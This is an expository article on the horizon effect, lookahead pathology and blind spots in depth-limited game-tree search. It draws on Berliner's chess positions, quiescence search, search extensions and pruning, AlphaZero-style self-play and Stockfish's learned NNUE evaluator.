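# The horizon effect and lookahead pathology in depth-limited search with learned evaluation

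## Depth-limited search, evaluation functions and learned evaluators

Depth-limited search chooses a move, or any other action, by working out what could follow for a limited number of steps and then estimating how good the resulting situations are. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing in the early 1950s. The search follows the rules of the game exactly, but the estimate is a guess. Programs need the estimate because most games are far too large to search to the end. Chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> positions, and a machine that took one nanosecond per position would need some 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> years. Programs also need to search, because an estimate made from a single position misses the effects of imminent captures and other tactics.

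Programs that look further ahead usually play better. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, point out that the standard methods all rely on this assumption, and that its support comes from practice, not theory.

### Minimax to a fixed depth

The root of a game tree is the current position. Each legal move leads to a new position, from which the opponent's legal moves lead to further positions, and so on. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. The positions where the tree ends are its leaves. In the complete tree, the leaves are finished games, and the rules determine the value of each, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

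Minimax carries those results back to the root. Where the program is to move, a position is worth as much as the best position the program can reach from it. Where the opponent is to move, it is worth as little as the worst one, on the assumption that the opponent will find the most damaging reply. Depth-limited minimax does the same on a tree that stops after *d* plies. That stopping depth is the horizon. At the horizon an evaluation function, a rule that estimates a position's value without looking further ahead, stands in for the result of the game. Apart from notation, Zuckerman and colleagues write the recursion like this:

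$$
V_d(s)=\begin{cases}
u(s) & \text{if the game is over at } s\\
e(s) & \text{if } d=0\\
\max_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if the program is to move}\\
\min_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *u(s)* is the true result of a finished game, *e(s)* is the evaluation function's estimate, and *s′* ranges over the positions reachable from *s* in one move.

In an example tree from Plaat, the program has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluation function has scored the nine leaves.

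| Program's move | Leaf values after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The opponent would answer each move with the reply that leads to the smallest number, shown in the last column. The program chooses the move with the largest number in that column, so the root is worth 2 and the move is B. The two leaves worth 6 do not affect the root's value because the opponent would avoid them. The decision depends on a handful of leaves, and the root's value is the score of one of them.

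Alpha-beta pruning skips any branch that can no longer affect the choice of move. Once the search has found that B is worth 2, it can rule out C after seeing that C's first leaf is worth 1, without evaluating the other two. The value of the chosen move is the same as in full minimax, but the number of leaves to examine can fall to about the square root of the full number, so a program can search up to twice as deep in the same time.

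People wrote the evaluation functions of classical chess programs by hand, typically as a weighted sum of features such as material (the pieces each side has left), mobility and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish this way. It adds that such a sum is considered accurate only in quiet positions, which have no captures or checks pending.

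A learned evaluator does the same job, but its values come from training on data. It can be used with different kinds of search. KnightCap, Giraffe and DeepChess, earlier chess programs that Silver and colleagues review, all use a neural network to evaluate the leaves of an alpha-beta search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree unevenly, putting more effort into some lines than others. It appeared in 2006 and soon did much better than minimax in Go. The program repeats one short routine, a simulation, hundreds or thousands of times before each move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the routine into four steps:

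1. Selection: starting at the root, the program goes down through the tree it has built so far, at each position taking the move with the highest score under a selection formula.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the new position's value.
4. Backup: it passes the estimate back along the path, updating the visit count and the average value of every move on the way.

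The original version evaluates the new position with a random playout, in which the program plays random moves to the end of the game and records who won.

The classic selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated every position in the tree as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines with too few plays to judge. In the version that Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, set out, the program picks the move *a* that maximises

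$$
\overline{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}
$$

where $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move, and *c* sets how much exploring the program does. At the opponent's turns the signs flip.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and *c* is 1. Move A has had 80 of them and averages 0.60; move B has had 20 and averages 0.50. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation goes to B, which has a lower average but a larger bonus because it has had fewer visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that under this rule the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit, but this does not guarantee that a search of 2,000 simulations will choose better than one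 of 1,000.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero, which extended it to chess and the Japanese game shogi, changed the recipe in two places. Both rely on a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, the prior, and the value output estimates the result of the game. (The first AlphaGo had a separate network for each, and the names policy network and value network have stuck.) The value network replaces random playouts: the program evaluates a new position with a single pass through the network. The policy network's prior steers exploration. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection score as

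$$
\overline{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{N(s)}\cdot\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}
$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the prior, $N(s)$ counts the visits to all moves from the position, and the other symbols play the same parts as in the UCT formula.

The prior makes a large difference. If the constant is 1 and the network gives the same two moves as before priors of 0.70 for A and 0.05 for B, A scores about 0.69 and B about 0.52, so the next simulation goes to A. AlphaGo Zero starts an unvisited move at an average of 0, so if A kept its average of 0.60, an unvisited third move with a prior of 0.001 would wait for roughly 360,000 simulations before its first visit. UCT would have tried it almost at once. Good priors therefore save a great deal of computation, but a very low prior on the right move can in practice remove it from the search.

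In a program of this kind, the horizon's depth varies from line to line. The tree runs deep along moves that have scored well or have a high prior, and may be only a ply or two deep elsewhere. Every line still stops somewhere, and unless the game ends there, the search relies on the network's estimate of the position's value.

*Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) gives the usual reason for combining search with a network this good, which is that search finds tactical sequences the network alone may miss. Measurements on AlphaGo Zero support this. When Silver and colleagues had the raw network play its most probable move, it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it used search. A gap of 200 points on this scale means that the stronger side wins about 75% of games.

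### How self-play trains the two networks

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from games against themselves, starting from random weights and the rules. At every move the program runs a search, AlphaZero with 800 simulations, and draws its move in proportion to the visit counts at the root. When the game ends, it stores each position together with two targets. One is π, the share of visits that each move received. The other is *z*, the result: in AlphaZero +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

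$$
l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2
$$

The first term pulls the value estimate *v* towards the game's result, the second pulls the move probabilities **p** towards the visit counts, and the third keeps the weights small.

The loop works because search usually picks stronger moves than the raw policy does. A policy trained to match the visit counts learns part of what the search found, so the next search starts from a better prior, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games this way.

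The two targets differ in quality. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes, the policy target is ready as soon as the search at that move finishes, whereas the value target has to wait for the end of the game. That one result then labels every position in the game, including those the eventual loser was winning until a late mistake. This label noise largely averages out over millions of games, but errors from missing experience do not. Training adds random noise to the prior at the root to vary the games, but the kinds of position that self-play rarely reaches still add almost nothing to the loss, so their value estimates can stay wrong.

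### Where the errors come from

A depth-limited search can go wrong because it stops too early or because it misjudges the leaf. The leaf worth 2 under move B in the small tree can illustrate both errors. Suppose an enemy knight there attacks two of the program's rooks. Counting the pieces gives 2, but the program can save only one rook, so the position is really worth −3. Searching two plies deeper would include the capture and lower B's value to −3, and the program would play A or C instead.

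Now suppose that nothing is about to happen at that leaf and the evaluator simply overrates positions of this type. Searching two plies deeper leads to more positions of the same type, which the evaluator also overrates, so the search still returns a value of 2 to the root. Zuckerman and colleagues observe that if many natural evaluation functions are wrong about one position, they are likely to be wrong about the positions that follow from it.

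Horizon errors and evaluation errors are not entirely separate. A search that reached the end of every line would need no evaluator, and a perfect evaluator would need only one ply of search, so a wrong move always requires both a limited search and an inaccurate evaluation. The practical difference is that searching a little deeper corrects horizon errors but not evaluation errors.

How a search combines its leaf evaluations also matters. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax passes a neural network's largest errors up to the root, while MCTS averages over many leaves, so errors tend to cancel. This is a good argument for errors that differ from leaf to leaf, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the leaves share. If the network overrates a hundred leaves by 0.3 each, their average is also 0.3 too high.

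A wrong value estimate also doesn't always lead to a wrong move. Adding 10 to every leaf in the small tree makes every estimate wrong by 10, but the program still plays B. Raising only the 1 under C to 3 makes C worth 3, so the program switches to C, even though the other eight estimates are still perfect. Decision accuracy, which is how often the search picks a correct move, is therefore different from the accuracy of the value estimates, which is how close they are to the true values. A move is correct if no other available move has a higher true minimax value.

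In a real game, deeper search can improve a program's moves without making its position values more accurate. In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the chess endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to mate. They added random noise to the database, used the noisy numbers as an evaluation function and searched up to 32 plies deep. With moderate noise, deeper searches returned values that were hardly more accurate than the noisy numbers themselves, and at some noise levels they were less accurate. Yet White needed fewer surplus moves to give mate as the search got deeper, until the improvement levelled off. Their explanation is that the search shifted the values of all the moves in a position by about the same amount, so it didn't change the order of the moves, which determines the program's choice.

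Search with an imperfect evaluator can fail in three ways. The horizon effect is an error that arises because a decisive event lies just past the search's depth limit, or because the program's own moves can push it there. In lookahead pathology, decisions get worse as the search gets deeper or larger without reaching the end of the game. A blind spot is a kind of position that a learned evaluator systematically misjudges, so the same error recurs throughout the search tree and carries over into the search's result.

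## Berliner's chess positions and the horizon effect

Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He had won the world correspondence chess championship before he began working on computer chess at age 40 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess*, 2017). He developed the idea of the horizon effect through a series of chess positions in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

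Other programmers had already run into the fault. Berliner cites reports going back to Christopher Strachey in 1952, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes Gary Boos, who in 1971 used the name "Ostrich Effect" for what seems to be the same fault. Berliner complained that nobody had properly catalogued its causes and consequences.

In Berliner's simplest example, White is behind in material and can take a rook with the queen. A one-ply search that only counts pieces stops right after the capture, when material is even, so it chooses the capture even though Black then takes the queen.

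By the 1970s programs had a standard defence against this, quiescence search, which continues with captures at the horizon until the position is calm enough to evaluate. Berliner's main claim was that programs with this defence can still miss threats. The main search considers quiet moves as well as captures, but the quiescence search usually considers only captures. If the program can delay a threat that begins with a quiet move until the quiescence search, that search will miss it. The thesis concludes that any program combining a maximum depth with a quiescence procedure is open to arbitrary errors.

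### The doomed bishop

In Berliner's best-known position, a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by pushing a pawn to c4. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, first published in German in 1983, remarks that any human player can tell at once that the bishop will be lost.

Now let a program search three plies (White, Black, White) and then try out captures. White also has a pawn that can advance to e5, where it attacks a black knight on f6. These are the lines that matter:

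| Three-ply line | What the capture search finds | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bb3 c4 2. any move | Black's pawn takes the bishop | loses the bishop |
| 1. e5 bxa4 2. exf6 | White has a knight in return for the bishop | about level |
| 1. e5 dxe5 2. Bb3 | Black has no capture that wins the bishop | loses one pawn |

After 1. e5 Black's better reply is to take the pawn, so the search gives the move a value of about −1. That is better than losing a bishop, so the program plays 1. e5. The refutation is the same pawn push to c4 as before, but it is now one ply past the horizon, and the quiescence search never tries it because it isn't a capture.

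After 1. e5 dxe5 the bishop is still under attack, and the program searches again and finds 2. Rxd7 Nxd7 3. Bb3. White gives up a rook for a bishop, and the search again reaches its horizon with White's own bishop apparently safe. On the usual scale, where a rook is worth 5 and a bishop 3, White loses another 2 points in this exchange. Its total loss is now 3 points, the value of the bishop it was trying to save, and Black can still play c4. Berliner reports seeing programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

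He called this the negative horizon effect, in which the program makes diversions that delay an unavoidable loss without preventing it. The diversions do more damage than the loss they delay. In another of Friedel's positions, Black could win easily by giving up a rook, but many programs of the time would have put four pawns in the way of White's bishop, one after another, and ended up with a draw.

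Friedel also exploited the effect against a commercial chess computer, the CC Sensory 9. White could take a trapped knight in the corner at once but would then lose the game, so he moved his king away from it instead. The computer's search showed that its natural winning move would let the king return and take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to push that capture past its horizon, and later gave up another for the same reason. Without those pawns it could only draw.

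### Taking a gain too early

In one version of the positive horizon effect, a program takes an advantage within its horizon when it could have forced a larger one by waiting. Berliner's example is an endgame in which White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn on d6, two moves from queening. Black has a knight that can stop the pawn only by being sacrificed for it.

A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn to d7 forces Black to take it with the knight, after which White's knight recaptures. White gains 2 points by winning a knight for a pawn, but must now give checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which Berliner calls a formidable task. The better plan is to bring the bishop to e5 and then to d4. Black can't prevent this, and the pawn then becomes a queen without Black being able to give up the knight for it. That gains about 8 points, but the search doesn't look far enough ahead to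 find it, so it chooses the 2-point gain.

A second example involves no captured pieces. White can open a file (a column of the board) for a rook at any time, and Black cannot prevent it. The right move is to place the rook on the file first. A three-ply search opens the file immediately, because the line it examines ends with White's rook in sole control of the file. One ply later, Black brings a rook to the same file, and most of the advantage disappears.

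In the other version of the positive effect, the search finds a gain that is not really available. White wants a knight on e5, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-ply search therefore starts with a pawn exchange and a rook exchange, which use up four plies, and puts the knight on e5 at the fifth. The search stops there, before the pawn can respond, and the evaluation function scores the knight as well placed. Berliner's definitions overlap a little here, since his wording for the negative effect also covers goals that only appear achievable.

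The positive effect is partly an error of evaluation and is harder to blame on search depth alone. Berliner concedes that nobody could fault even a five-ply search for missing the bishop manoeuvre in the pawn endgame. The program lacks the knowledge that an unstoppable pawn keeps its value and that it can therefore look for the best way to use the pawn.

### Why delay looks cheap

To illustrate the negative effect, suppose Black will capture a white bishop worth 3 at ply 2 and nothing can save it. White can sacrifice pawns worth 1 each. Each sacrifice takes two plies, one for the offer and one for Black's capture, so one sacrifice delays the loss of the bishop to ply 4.

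A three-ply search compares −3 for losing the bishop with −1 for giving up a pawn, and the program gives up the pawn. Two plies later, the bishop again faces capture at ply 2. The first pawn is now missing from every line, so it doesn't affect the new decision, and the comparison is still −1 against −3. If White has three such pawns, the program loses all of them and then the bishop, for a total of −6 instead of the −3 it would have had by accepting the loss at the start.

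With a deeper search, it takes more pawns to hide the same loss:

| Search depth | Pawns needed to hide the loss | Value of delaying | Value of accepting the loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plies | 1 | −1 | −3 | delay |
| 5 plies | 2 | −2 | −3 | delay |
| 7 plies | 3 | −3 | −3 | tie |
| 9 plies | 4 | −4 | −3 | accept |

More generally, let *d* be the search depth, *L* the ply at which the loss is due, *V* the value of the doomed piece and *c* the cost of each delaying move. Provided that *L* is no greater than *d*, the number of delaying moves needed to hide the loss is

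$$
k=\left\lfloor\frac{d-L}{2}\right\rfloor+1
$$

and the program delays whenever it has that many available and *kc* is less than *V*.

The nine-ply program gets this position right, but it still delays the loss when the doomed piece is a queen worth 9, since four pawns are worth only 4. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives a real position of this kind. A white bishop attacks Black's queen along the board's long diagonal, and Black can block the diagonal with one pawn after another. After eight plies White has taken four pawns and Black still has the queen, so an eight-ply search with a simple capture search at the end may return a line in which giving up four pawns appears to save the queen.

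The nine-ply program can also go wrong over the bishop. Suppose it first finds the loss earlier in the game, when the capture is still eight plies away. A single pawn now pushes the capture to ply 10, and the comparison is back to −1 against −3. If the program gives up the pawn immediately, then after Black takes it the capture is eight plies away again, and the same choice comes round. (It might instead play something useful and leave the sacrifice for later in its planned line. The capture then comes closer, hiding it takes more pawns, and eventually the program lets the bishop go.)

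The formula depends only on the gap between *d* and *L*, so searching two plies deeper corrects the choice in some positions, but the same mistake reappears where the loss is two plies further away. Extra depth still helps in practice, because a program that finds a threat earlier has a better chance of avoiding it altogether, and because delaying moves run out. A delaying move must give the opponent a reason to answer it, which is why Hyatt (2006), in *What is horizon effect?*, names checks and captures as the most common ones.

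Before Berliner wrote, Greenblatt's program, the strongest of the late 1960s, already searched two plies further whenever it found a new best line, to test whether the line still looked good. In the bishop position, the extra two plies are enough to reveal the pawn push to c4. Berliner called the method a stop-gap because it still missed threats that take two moves to carry out. He thought programmers seldom noticed this flaw only because their programs were too weak for such threats to matter much.

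### The forecast about master-level chess

Berliner used these positions to argue more broadly that programs whose computing time grew exponentially with search depth would never reach master level. Programs had barely improved between 1968 and 1973, when none could hold a rating above Class C, a little below the median for tournament players. The best of them searched about five plies. He estimated from his own experience that a master must look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, and he gave as an example a 19-ply checkmating combination that a former world champion had played while facing 20 opponents at once. Every two extra plies multiplied the computing time by about 20, so searching 14 plies would take about 700,000 times as long as searching five.

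Berliner's alternative was a program that searched far fewer moves and applied more chess knowledge to each. The prototype, CAPS-II, regularly searched to ten plies by following only moves relevant to a specific problem. It solved some deep tactical exercises that other programs could not, but missed others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it did not play complete games well.

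Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, took the opposite approach. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle's special-purpose circuits examined 160,000 positions per second by 1980. That year it won a playoff for the world computer championship against Chaos, one of the last programs to search selectively. Marsland considers the match perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. In 1983 the machine earned a US master rating, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives as 2250.

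Belle reached master-level play with far less depth than Berliner had thought necessary. According to a post in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle*, Belle searched eight plies, six in hardware and two in software, and its speed rose from about 1,000 positions per second in 1977 to 160,000 in 1980. By Berliner's rule, going from five plies to eight takes about 90 times as much computing. So his forecast was wrong both because computers sped up faster than he expected and because master-level play needed fewer plies.

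Berliner later built a fast searching machine himself, called Hitech. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it examined 175,000 positions per second, became the first computer to reach the rank of senior master, and in 1988 was the first to beat a grandmaster. Students at the same university built Deep Thought, which reached a rating of 2500 in 1989. In 1997 an IBM team won the $100,000 prize for the first machine to beat a world champion, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

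Berliner used one of the thesis positions to argue that programs needed a global strategy. White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns, whereas a five-ply program would move the king to the centre and then move aimlessly. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, asked entrants at that year's world computer championship to try the position. All their programs solved it by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds, with help from tables that stored positions they had already searched. The position doesn't involve the horizon effect, though, so these solutions don't show whether the effect had gone away.

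The horizon effect persisted despite the forecast. After Deep Thought's success, Marsland still called it an unresolved defect that all programs showed, though less often when their quiescence search used more knowledge. Modern engines solve Friedel's rook position in a second or two, but the mechanism behind the effect remains. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, held in 2006 that programmers could reduce the effect but never eliminate it. The Chessprogramming wiki also quotes a 1998 exchange in which Amir Ban, another chess programmer, rejected the suggestion that programs just needed to get faster. Ban thought that exposure to horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching deeper everywhere was a poor way to reduce the damage.

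## How chess engines extend the search in unstable positions

Claude Shannon warned in 1950 that an evaluation function makes sense only in fairly quiet positions. At about the same time, Alan Turing designed a chess program that addressed this problem. It looked at every move and every reply, then followed only captures and a few other forcing moves until none remained. Turing called positions with no such moves "dead", and the program evaluated only those. He found it easier to work through the program by hand than to run it on a machine, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990).

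Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, estimate that searching every line one ply deeper multiplies the number of positions by about six, even with alpha-beta pruning. In the 1970s an extra ply added about 200 rating points to a program's strength, but the deeper search could still stop in the middle of an exchange. Programmers therefore began to reserve part of the search for unstable positions.

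### Quiescence search

Quiescence search starts where the main search stops. It relies on the fact that a player doesn't usually have to capture anything, so a position should be worth at least its own static evaluation to the side to move. Programmers call this the stand-pat score, after the poker term for keeping the cards one has. If *e(s)* is the evaluation from the point of view of the side to move, and *C(s)* is the set of positions that side can reach with a capture, then the quiescence value is

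$$
Q(s)=\max\Bigl(e(s),\ \max_{s'\in C(s)} -Q(s')\Bigr)
$$

The minus sign switches to the opponent's point of view. When there are no captures, *Q(s)* is *e(s)* and the search stops. Every capture removes a piece from the board, so the captures always run out eventually. A player in check can't stand pat, so the program tries every legal reply, and if there are none the position is checkmate. Some programs also try checks that capture nothing, usually only on the first ply of the quiescence search.

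Alpha-beta pruning applies here too, with two bounds. The lower bound, α, is the score that the side to move can already get elsewhere in the tree. The upper bound, β, is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position by choosing differently earlier. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a guide to Stockfish's source code, shows how the routine uses them:

1. Evaluate the position to get the stand-pat score.
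2. If that score is at least β, return it without trying any captures.
3. If it is above α, raise α to it, so that a capture has to do better than standing pat.
4. Make each capture in turn and run the same routine on the new position from the opponent's side. If a result reaches β, stop.
5. Return the best score found.

An exchange on e5 shows the difference this makes. Black has a pawn on e5, a knight on c6 and a rook on e8; White has a knight on f3 and a rook on e1. Material is level until the last move of the main search, when White's knight takes the pawn and the static count becomes +1 for White. After that, the only possible captures are on e5. All scores below are from White's side.

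| Position | Side to move | Stand-pat score | Value after the best capture | Quiescence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's knight has taken the pawn | Black | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Black's knight has taken the knight | White | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| White's rook has taken the knight | Black | +1 | −4 | −4 |
| Black's rook has taken the rook | White | −4 | no captures | −4 |

The search computes the values in the table from the bottom up. White should not take with the rook, because Black's rook would take it, so White stands pat at −2. Black should take the knight, since −2 for White is better for Black than +1. White therefore loses a knight for a pawn, whereas the static count showed White a pawn ahead. A program that had to play out every capture would also get the value wrong, returning −4.

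The bounds can save even this much work. If White had already found another move worth +2, the engine could reject this line from Black's stand-pat score alone. Black can hold White to +1 by doing nothing, which is already worse for White than +2, so the engine doesn't need to find Black's better move.

Stockfish cuts the work further by skipping captures that look unpromising. It skips a capture if the static evaluation, the value of the captured piece and a safety margin add up to less than α. It also estimates the result of the likely recaptures on the target square and skips captures that lose too much material there. After searching the first two moves in a position, it skips most of the rest, with exceptions for checks, promotions and recaptures. However, a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate can look like a bad capture, so the quiescence search may never try it.

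### What a capture search misses

Quiescence search often misses threats against the side to move. In the small tree used earlier to introduce minimax, an enemy knight attacks two of the program's rooks at a leaf worth 2, and it is the program's turn. If the program has no captures, it stands pat and the search returns 2, although it is about to lose a rook. The stand-pat score assumes the player has a quiet move that keeps the position as good as it looks, and here there isn't one. A capture search also misses quiet threats by the opponent, like the pawn push that traps Berliner's bishop.

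The same assumption fails in zugzwang, where any move makes a player's position worse. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the opponent's pawn, and neither pawn can move. The player to move must therefore move the king away, losing the pawn and the game. Neither side has a legal capture, so a quiescence search that counts material returns 0 no matter whose turn it is.

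In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break down. An evaluation function may still give the stronger side a large advantage, for example because it has an extra bishop. There may be no captures, or only captures that throw away the advantage, so quiescence search leaves the score unchanged. A deeper main search may reach only more positions with the same extra bishop. Slow plans cause the opposite error, a score that is too low, because a player may need ten quiet moves to turn a small advantage into a gain that the evaluation function can measure.

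### Following checks and forced replies further

Other methods extend the main search, before quiescence search takes over. In a check extension, the program doesn't count a reply to check towards the depth limit. Marsland explains that a player in check has only a few legal replies, so following them takes little computation.

Check extensions also make it harder to hide a loss behind a series of checks. In the earlier example, it took four delaying moves to hide a loss due at ply 2 from a nine-ply search. If the delaying moves are checks and the replies don't count toward the depth limit, each check uses one ply instead of two, so the program needs eight checks, which it may not have.

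Singular extensions apply the same idea to any position with only one good move. At the 1986 North American championship, Feng-hsiung Hsu noticed that two other programs had played into lines where every move was forced. Neither program had calculated how the line would end, and the one that came out ahead was lucky. Hsu proposed searching deeper wherever the program finds only one good reply. As Hsu and colleagues explain, a player about to lose a trapped bishop usually has fewer and fewer good replies as the line goes on, until only one is left, so the extra depth goes to the lines where a loss is closest.

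A program can't tell that a move is the only good one without looking at the others, and searching them all to full depth would cost too much. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, it uses a shallower search and a lower target score. For a move *A* that has scored $V(A)$ in a search of depth *d*, the test is roughly

$$
V_{r}(m) < V(A)-\delta \quad\text{for every other move } m
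$$

where *r* is a depth smaller than *d*, often about half of it, and δ is a margin. If *A* scores +0.30 and the margin is 0.50, the program only has to ask whether any other move reaches −0.20. If none does, *A* is singular and the program searches it one ply deeper. Many current engines, Stockfish among them, use a cheaper version that tests only the best move remembered from an earlier search of the position.

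An evaluation error does more harm in singular positions, where only one move wins, because misjudging that move makes a won position look lost. If a player has three winning moves, the program can misjudge two of them and still find the third. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Günther Schrüfer linked singular positions to lookahead pathology in his 1988 doctoral thesis.

Hsu's group first used singular extensions in ChipTest, the forerunner of Deep Thought, and kept them for Deep Blue. ChipTest won the 1987 North American championship without losing a point and once surprised a master by announcing mate in 19 moves. It searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, and many people attributed its success to its speed. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that singular extensions were the larger factor.

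That estimate seems to have been too high. In the forum thread *ELO value of TTSE?*, Tom asked other chess programmers how much they had gained from the version that needs less computation, and the answers ranged from nothing to about 60 Elo points. One programmer measured a gain of 36 points but thought his 500 games were too few for an accurate figure. Another gained 10 to 20 points after many attempts to tune the depth of the test. Robert Hyatt had tried the full original method and gained nothing, and he recalled Hsu and Campbell telling him that the benefit was much smaller than they had first thought.

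The gain from singular extensions depends heavily on what else the program does. Beal and Smith (1995) tried several extension rules, alone and together, on a fixed set of positions and compared the number of positions searched. Singular extensions helped a great deal when added to a plain fixed-depth search, but did harm in a program that already extended checks and recaptures and used null-move pruning, probably because those methods already reached many of the same lines. However, singular extensions were worth 60 Elo points in Stockfish, a program full of such methods, according to a code change listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018). By the usual Elo formula, that means scoring about 58.5% against the same program without them.

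### Searching unpromising lines less

Hyatt also pointed out in that thread that searching one move more deeply has the same effect as searching all the others less deeply. Modern engines search many moves less deeply. The time they save lets them search the remaining lines further, but they can make horizon errors in the shortened lines at depths they would otherwise have reached.

In null-move pruning, the program lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess don't allow, and searches the resulting position two or three plies less deeply than usual. If the score still reaches β, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well and stops searching the position. In *SF has no null window search in quiesce*, another forum thread, Hyatt compares this with the stand-pat cut-off, which also ends the search if doing nothing is good enough.

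Null-move pruning therefore also fails in zugzwang, and more badly. Suppose White is to move in the pawn ending above. If White passes, Black has to give up the pawn on e5, so the search scores the position as winning for White. But White has to move, and loses. Engines usually turn null-move pruning off when the player to move is in check or has only a king and pawns, or when the previous move in the search was also a pass. Some check the result with a shallower search of real moves before using it.

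The shallower search can also miss an ordinary threat. Suppose the program has ten plies left to search. After a normal move it would have nine, but after a pass with a three-ply reduction it has six. If the opponent has a threat that takes eight plies to show a gain, the six-ply search misses it, and the program may reject the position as too good for the side to move.

Late move reductions depend on the order in which the program tries moves. The program puts the likely best moves first, such as winning captures and moves that have worked well elsewhere in the tree. It searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves scores above α, the program searches it again to full depth. But the benefit of a good quiet move may appear only beyond the depth of the reduced search. The program then doesn't search the move again, so it can miss a good move just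 because it placed that move late in the order.

Tests of other pruning rules in Stockfish show roughly how much strength an engine can gain by searching less. A January 2020 update, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), gives estimates of about 50 Elo points for one rule that skips moves unlikely to reach α and about 200 for a group of rules that skip moves near the horizon. Each test used 20,000 fast games, with an error of about 3 points either way. The benefit of the time saved clearly outweighs the harm from any new mistakes these rules cause.

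### Stockfish 19 and its learned evaluator

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, combines a highly selective search with a learned evaluator called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Programmers first used this kind of network in shogi, and Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the network's inputs describe the position and change only slightly after each move. In the simplest version, moving a knight switches off the input for its old square and switches on the one for its new square. The program can then update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it from scratch.

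That makes the network fast enough to use in an alpha-beta search. On the most powerful hardware, the previous release could search more than 500 million positions per second. In August 2023, the project removed the old handwritten evaluation, which was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*.

The usual training method leaves exchanges to the search. The project's training software has an option to skip positions where the king is in check or the best move is a capture. Jon Dart (jdart), who wrote the chess engine Arasan, confirms in *NNUE — Newbie Questions* that using this option is recommended. The value of a position in the middle of an exchange depends on who captures what next, which quiescence search can work out from the rules. The network can then be trained to evaluate features of quiet positions, such as king safety and how well the pawns support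 each other.

The division isn't perfect, because the network computes the stand-pat score even when the position isn't quiet. In the exchange on e5, for example, the program had to evaluate the position after every capture. The search can raise a score that is too low if the side to move has a good capture, but it can't lower one that is too high, because the side to move can always stand pat and a score at or above β ends the search before it tries any captures.

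Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs to its neural network that show which pieces are under threat. According to the release notes, these inputs make the evaluations more accurate. They also give the network some information that a capture search lacks, such as when a knight is attacking two rooks.

The same release relied heavily on correction history. When the search finds that the network's evaluations have been too high or too low in positions with a certain pattern, the program adjusts later evaluations of similar positions. The code in *Quiescent Search* applies such a correction to the stand-pat score before comparing it with β. Correction history helps with errors that recur across the tree, as long as the search reaches positions that reveal them.

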